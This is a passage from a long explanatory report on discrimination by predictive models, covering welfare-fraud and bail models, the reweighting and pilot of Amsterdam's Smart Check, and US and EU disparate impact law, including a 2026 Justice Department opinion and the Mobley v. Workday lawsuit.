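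DUO has chosen students for checks at random since June 2023. It hopes to build a new risk model, but *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), the education ministry's progress report, states that DUO still lacks enough clean data on past checks to validate one. Random checks should gradually supply such data because they don't depend on the old suspicions.

### Fraud models that learned from past investigations

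Rotterdam trained a model on its own past investigations of welfare recipients, so the labels depended on whom investigators had chosen to examine and how they had judged what they found. The Pulitzer Center reports that a 2023 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports found the model biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Rotterdam no longer uses the model.

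In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have identified the bias before using the model. The model disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas, which the researchers trace to the categories in the data and the history of Dutch welfare. Part of that check needs no statistics, because some variables, such as fluency in Dutch, are obviously related to migration.

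Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to look for fraud among parents who claimed benefits for days spent caring for a sick child. In 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree.

In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its own analysis in February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said this raised no immediate concern about discrimination because staff always made the final decision. That answer is not enough, because staff decisions made the disparity much larger in the Dutch student-grant checks.

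Only checks on a random sample could show how much of these gaps comes from faulty labels rather than real differences in error or fraud. Many agencies have not done even simpler tests. France's family benefits agency, for instance, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, partly to make its checks on welfare applicants fairer. The city investigates welfare applications that look suspicious, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home without warning, and the investigation may delay payments. Smart Check was supposed to replace the first screening by caseworkers, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more errors.

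The designers used a type of model whose predictions are easy to inspect. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city also consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, and they approved the project.

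In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for Amsterdam to end the project, arguing that the intrusion was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council also objected to specific variables such as year of birth, and the designers responded by removing potentially discriminatory ones.

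The labels were still a weakness. They came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

The first tests found a bias against migrants. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and calculated four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
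| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest unfairness to non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests unfairness to Dutch ones. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups had different base rates. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so 47% and 60% were labelled as needing one.

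The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers too. They had the opposite tendency, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

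### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. A common way to do this is to give each case the weight

weight = share of cases expected if group and label were unrelated / actual share of cases

Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were. Half of the people are Western and half were labelled worth investigating, so if the label were independent of nationality, 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% would be both. The actual share is 40 of 200, or 20%, so their weight is 25/20 = 1.25.

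| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.833 = 50 |
| Not worth investigating | 60 × 0.833 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

After reweighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so a feature that only reveals nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. Amsterdam's weights changed in the same directions as these. The method needs each person's nationality during training, but the finished model doesn't use it.

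After the repair, the model wrongly flagged people with Western and non-Western nationalities at almost the same rate on the data the city had. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Other gaps remained or grew. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, the last measure in the earlier table, widened substantially. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such discrimination is harder to detect in narrower subgroups because they contain fewer people.

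### The pilot

In mid-2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

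openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and in which the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance. During the pilot, the model replaced the old screening completely, according to Lighthouse Reports, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications. Neither account is therefore strong evidence that the model was better or worse than caseworkers.

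"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in six. The pilot could have found a large bias, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

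The excess investigations have a likelier explanation. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If exactly half the training cases were worth investigating, compared with 7% of real applicants, that score would overstate the risk:

odds in training = 0.56/0.44 = 1.27

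odds among applicants = 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

These odds correspond to a probability of about 9%, so the model would flag people who were very unlikely to need investigation. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off could easily have solved this problem, but has no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In its entry for *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, the city still describes the model as fairer than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It reached that conclusion before the pilot.

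The city then returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center investigation that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city had promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but repeatedly postponed it. Stopping the model was reasonable after such a weak pilot, but it did not make the treatment of applicants fairer than before.

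### Bail in New York

A model can also be less discriminatory than the people who use it. In New York City, judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of a model that predicted which defendants would miss their court dates. According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, the risk of missing court was the only legal ground for the decision in the city's less serious cases.

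Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI* reports that following the model's ranking could have cut the jail population by 40% without an increase in crime. It could also have reduced the over-representation of Black and Hispanic people in jail. (The model predicted missed court dates, so "crime" is a loose term here.)

An invented example shows how one ranking can achieve both. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 defendants, of whom 100 have a 50% chance of missing court and 400 have a 10% chance. Judges can't tell the higher-risk defendants from the lower-risk ones very well, and they are more suspicious of group B.

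| | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed from group A | 50 high-risk, 50 low-risk | 70 high-risk |
| Jailed from group B | 50 high-risk, 150 low-risk | 70 high-risk |
| Jailed in total | 300 | 140 |
| Released defendants who miss court | 100 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.1 = 110 | 60 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.1 = 110 |

The model selects fewer than half as many people for jail as the judges did, and equal numbers from each group, because it doesn't select low-risk defendants. The judges' mistakes harmed group B most, so correcting them helps that group most.

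The choice of label probably helped in New York, because courts record whether every released defendant appears, regardless of where the police patrol. But jailed defendants have no recorded outcome, so the estimated gains rely on comparisons between lenient and strict judges or on assumptions. The study also simplified the judges' task to a choice between release and detention, leaving out the amount of bail.

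Another model built from New York bail records recommended releasing white defendants eight percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, even though its training data did not include race. A court that replaced biased judges with such a model could reduce its racial disparity and still treat equally risky defendants differently.

The gains also depend on judges following the model, and judges often override it. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release lower-risk defendants without money bail. In borderline cases, the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50%, perhaps because they protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. But judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and the gap in how they treated Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew.

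## Is unintended discrimination wrong, and is it unlawful?

The Dutch state is compensating students for home visits, although auditors found no sign that any official's prejudice led to the visits. The payments are based on the idea that someone can be a victim of discrimination when nobody meant to discriminate. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, and the US government now disputes a long-standing legal rule that relies on the same idea.

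### Disrespect, harm and past injustice

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect. We owe everyone recognition as a person whose interests count equally and who makes their own choices. A landlord who turns away Black tenants because they are Black denies them that recognition. But an employer who gives every applicant's interests equal weight disrespects nobody by adopting a rule that happens to disadvantage one group. The result may be unjust, but it isn't wrong in the way the landlord's conduct is.

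People can be disrespectful without being hostile, however. An employer who would have tested a tool carefully if it threatened people like themselves, but did not test its effect on others, has given those others' interests less weight. At St George's, the manager who told a junior administrator to keep quiet about the program arguably did the same. Disrespect is harder to find in the case of Impact Pro, whose developers had an ordinary business reason for predicting cost. Yet the sick patients who missed out seem to have a complaint whatever the developers were thinking.

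In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), the political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong, when it is wrong, because it makes people worse off. Harm does not depend on intent, so on this view unintended discrimination can be as wrong as deliberate discrimination. He limits group discrimination to socially salient groups, meaning groups whose membership matters in many areas of life. Rejecting applicants because of the font on their CVs therefore doesn't count, even if they lose the same jobs as people who are discriminated against.

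But some discrimination harms nobody. Suppose a racist manager rejects a Black applicant who finds a better job the next day. The applicant is better off but still seems wronged. A defender of the harm account can reply that such discrimination usually does harm, but that does not explain why this applicant seems wronged.

Competition for jobs causes another difficulty, because somebody has to lose. Lippert-Rasmussen gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. If a job is worth 10 units to each of two applicants, and the poorer one's losses count one and a half times, rejecting that applicant does 15 units of harm instead of 10. But the weight depends on how badly off a person is, so a poor member of the majority could have a stronger claim than a rich member of a protected group.

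Deborah Hellman, a US law professor, gives past injustice a larger role in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). One of her examples is an insurer that treats victims of domestic violence as bad risks because they are more likely to be hurt again. Her argument has four steps:

1. The victims have suffered an injustice.
2. The injustice left them with a trait, a higher risk of injury, that the insurer wants to avoid.
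3. By charging them more because of that trait, the insurer adds to the injustice.
4. Everyone has a reason not to add to an injustice, even one they did not cause.

Hellman treats this as one reason among several, so a serious enough business need could outweigh it. The argument fits Impact Pro closely, since the tool in effect offered Black patients less help because they had lacked care in the past. It also applies when predictions are accurate, as when an insurer charges a high premium to someone whose lungs were damaged because segregation confined their family to a district full of factories.

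One objection is that the cause of a disadvantage may not matter to the decision. Suppose two applicants lack the same qualification, one because a segregated school never taught the subject and the other because of a long childhood illness. The employer rejects both for the same reason, and it isn't obvious why only the first rejection would be objectionable. Employers also seldom know which applicants' weaknesses come from injustice.

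Eidelson returned to this question in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) and gave more weight to future effects. Decisions that keep sorting people by race or sex, even unintentionally, help sustain a society in which status and opportunity differ along those lines. On this view, the injustice lies in the distribution of opportunities, and "discrimination" may be the wrong name for it.

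It is then harder to explain why one employer should pay to correct a pattern that schools, banks and governments created, when taxes could spread the cost. One answer is that disadvantage passes from one stage of life to the next partly through hiring and lending, so employers and banks may be able to interrupt that process more cheaply than anyone else.

The choice between these accounts matters most when a model is accurate. Anyone can object to a tool that overlooks sick patients or capable workers, because it fails at its purpose. If the predictions are correct, an objection has to be based on harm, history or distribution.

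### Keeping a system after learning of the disparity

An employer who knows that a tool rejects more women may still not intend the disparity. A dentist foresees pain without aiming at it, and would be glad to avoid it. Likewise, an employer who only wants good workers would be glad if the disparity disappeared.

Foreseen harm still needs a justification. The dentist can justify the pain because the tooth needs treatment and no painless method would work. An employer who keeps the tool needs a similar justification, which means looking for less harmful alternatives. Optum worked with researchers on a new label after they showed it the disparity. If it had refused a cheap and effective correction, its earlier innocence would have been a poor excuse. Eidelson could describe such a refusal as disrespect. For Lippert-Rasmussen, patients suffer the same harm before and after the discovery, though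 the company is more to blame afterwards.

If organisations are blamed only for bias they know about, they have a reason not to look for it. France's family benefits agency, for example, had never audited its model for bias. A duty to check would remove this incentive. Anyone who automates thousands of decisions about people can foresee that a disparity is likely, so not knowing about it is a good excuse only if they tried to find out.

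The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, does not prohibit a rule merely because lawmakers foresaw that it would disadvantage one group. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for many state jobs at a time when over 98% of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the rule because legislators had not adopted it in order to exclude women, although they knew it would.

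### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for some jobs. The lower courts found that it had not intended to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and had no significant connection with doing the job well.

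Congress wrote this rule into Title VII in 1991. The National Women's Law Center, a campaign group, explains how a claim works in NWLC's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026):

1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
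3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less harmful practice that would meet the employer's needs.

Suppose a company's model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and passes 300 from group A and 180 from group B. Group B's selection rate is 60% of group A's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (80%) as evidence of adverse impact, so this gap would count.

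Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 applicants from each group, a 12-point gap is more than six standard errors wide, too large to plausibly attribute to chance. If each group had only 50 applicants and the model passed 15 from one and 9 from the other, the ratio of pass rates would be the same, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

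The worker must also identify the practice that caused the gap. A learned model may combine hundreds of features in ways nobody can separate. Title VII allows a court to treat a decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated, so an applicant could probably challenge the whole model. But a rejected applicant rarely has the figures needed to begin a case, because the employer or its software supplier holds them.

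### Why good predictions can protect a model with biased labels

Employers usually show that a hiring test is job-related by comparing its scores with a measure of how well people work. If that measure is biased, a discriminatory model can pass this check. Suppose a company has 100 workers from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group do good work. Supervisors recognise all 50 in group A but only 25 in group B. The table compares a model that perfectly predicts the supervisors' ratings with one that perfectly predicts the work.

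| | Model trained on ratings | Model trained on actual work |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50 | 50 |
| Selected from group B | 25 | 50 |
| Agreement with supervisors' ratings | 100% | 87.5% |
| Agreement with actual work | 87.5% | 100% |

The company can truthfully tell a court that its model predicts job ratings perfectly. If the worker proposes the fairer model as an alternative, the company can add that the fairer model predicts those ratings less well. Barocas and Selbst warned that disparate impact law would often fail against data mining for this reason, since the purpose of data mining is to find features that predict the chosen target.

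The law offers some protection against this. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a company's evidence for its tests partly because it relied on supervisors' rankings that used a vague standard. The 1978 guidelines also warn about bias in subjective ratings and tell employers to examine their performance measures for unfairness to any group. These rules can expose a faulty label, but only if somebody challenges the ratings. If the label is accurate, the worker may have no better alternative to propose, even if past injustice caused the difference the label records.

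Title VII also restricts how an employer can correct unintended discrimination. Since 1991 it has banned the use of different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. This rules out one way of equalising error rates, but it does not stop an employer from choosing a better label and applying it to everyone.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, enforces Title VII. Its chair asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, whether the agency's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) concludes that the approach is unconstitutional.

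The Office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so employers who fear liability for unequal results have an incentive to adjust those results by race. The Office concludes that liability for effects alone pushes employers into the discrimination that the Constitution forbids.

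In New Haven, Connecticut, white firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, but warned in a separate opinion that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law was constitutional.

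To avoid declaring the statute invalid, the Office reads it as a way of detecting practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar reading of part of the Voting Rights Act. The Office would change each step of a claim:

| Step | What Title VII requires | How the Office would apply it |
|---|---|---|
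| Cause | The worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The worker must also give specific facts showing this from the start of the case |
| Justification | The employer shows the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible link to the job fails |
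| Alternative | The worker shows that the employer refuses a less harmful alternative | The worker must prove the alternative is equally effective, including on cost, and loses if this is reasonably debatable |

Under this reading, the model trained on supervisors' ratings would almost certainly survive a legal challenge, because ratings have a plausible link to the job. Measuring actual work would probably cost more than reusing ratings, so the worker would also struggle to prove that the fairer model was an equally effective alternative. However, the Office accepts that refusing an alternative with no disadvantages can suggest intent, so an employer who knowingly rejected one could still lose.

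The opinion could also discourage employers from repairing their models. The Office writes that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that found a racial gap and then changed its label might have to show that it did so to measure work more accurately. The company in the example above could show this easily, but real evidence about labels is rarely so clear.

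### What the critics say

Former EEOC officials published a reply on 1 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination, and that since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They add that *Callais* concerned race-based voting districts, and that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*.

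The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson make a similar case in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). They argue that the text of the statute contradicts the Office's claim that the rule requires racial proportionality, and that the Office offers no evidence that the rule forces employers to discriminate.

The incentive the Office describes is plausible, and New Haven's decision is an example, but one city's decision does not show how common such responses are. New Haven also lost in the Supreme Court, which held that an employer can't take race-based action to avoid a disparate impact claim unless it has strong evidence that it would be liable. The law therefore already discourages the behaviour the Office fears.

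*Griggs* is also difficult for the Office because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite the finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The Office replies that there was a serious risk that the company had intended to discriminate. Its jobs were segregated, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts may explain why the company would also lose under the Office's reading, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

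Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the existing rule as a check on AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). In her view, any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Employers can determine this without knowing anyone's motives, which makes the rule unusually suitable for software.

### Who has to follow the opinion

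The opinion guides federal agencies, but it doesn't bind courts. As Husch Blackwell explains, it cannot amend Title VII or override the Supreme Court, and workers and state agencies can still bring claims. It also doesn't address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims by older workers in 2005, although employers can defend against these claims more easily than against claims under Title VII.

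The Supreme Court could adopt the Office's reasoning in a later case. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a supportive post on The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims, which would put the question before the courts.

Federal enforcement had already declined. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory in civil rights cases. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department withdrew its own disparate impact rule in July 2026.

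Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines, so rescinding them would remove the federal instruction to look for bias in performance ratings. *Albemarle* and the statute would remain, but small employers are more likely to read guidance than a Supreme Court judgment.

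### State laws

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

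Colorado went further in 2024 with an AI law that required the developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and drops the general duty of care. It relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and an applicant will have to rely on them to challenge a disparity.

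New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. A state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. An audit requirement does little if nobody checks whether employers comply, and publishing a disparity doesn't oblige them to remove it.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday and was rejected every time. The 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (Lin) describes the case as a claim that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

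No court has found that Workday's hiring tools discriminate. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She was ruling on Workday's request to dismiss the case, so she assumed that the alleged facts were true and decided whether they could support a legal claim. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers, because it was plausible that they had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

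This ruling matters beyond Workday because, if only employers were liable, a supplier could sell the same faulty model to thousands of companies and applicants would have to sue each one separately.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026, she let claims under California law continue, including those of people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. HR Dive reports that Workday had not disputed that it designed and controlled its tools from California.

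The judge also allowed a disability claim to continue, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The plaintiffs allege that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

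Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its tools use only qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests them to make sure they don't harm protected groups. Ignoring protected traits would not rule out discrimination through proxies, so the test results could be important evidence. But on 29 May 2026, another judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. The judge found that legal privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

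Legal privilege may encourage companies to test their systems honestly, since they needn't fear giving evidence to an opponent. It also makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether a company knew about a disparity and kept using its system anyway.

The next major decision is whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse nationwide class claims and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses which features to use and how. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective.

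If employers' settings differ enough, there may be no single practice to challenge, and thousands of people would have to bring their own cases. A joint claim makes more sense if the same model produced similar results for most employers. According to Mills, the hearing on the age collective is on 9 March 2027. The June opinion does not cover the age claim or bind Lin on the race and sex claims.

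### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law calls similar cases indirect discrimination. This occurs when a neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A claimant doesn't have to prove intent. The protected traits and areas of life depend on the directive. EU rules on race cover housing and services as well as employment, while those on age and disability mainly cover employment.

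The necessity requirement is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, under which a practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Under the necessity requirement, an employer who trained a model on biased ratings would have to explain why it needed them when a fairer measure of work was available. A court can still accept an unequal result if the aim is important and cannot be achieved by a less harmful method.

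The EU's Court of Justice also recognises harm to people outside the disadvantaged group. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters about six metres high in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A non-Roma shopkeeper in the district complained that she couldn't read her meter. The court held that she could rely on the ban on race discrimination because the measure disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. A similar argument might help someone whom a model rejects because of their postcode, even if they don't belong to the group the postcode indicates.

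Secrecy can also count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), Danish workers could not tell how their employer calculated individual pay supplements. The court held that if women earned less on average under such a system, the employer had to prove that it did not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to an opaque model, but claimants would still need figures comparing men and women, which rejected applicants seldom have.

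### The AI Act's rules on data

Discrimination law usually deals with a system after it has harmed someone. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the data that go into high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and access to public benefits.

Developers must document where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the developers assume the data measure. A developer who used medical costs to represent illness would have to state that assumption, which an auditor could then question. Developers must also look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, particularly where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

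The act also permits developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data would work, subject to strict safeguards. Developers can't measure the disparity without such data, but the act doesn't require anyone to collect it.

Article 10 doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable or which error rates should be equal. Those measures can conflict, so developers and regulators still have to choose between them. A dataset can also meet every requirement and accurately record an inequality that past injustice caused. In that case, the ban on indirect discrimination is more useful than Article 10.

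EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they have postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European applicant who suspects a hiring model of discrimination has to rely mainly on older equality and data protection laws.
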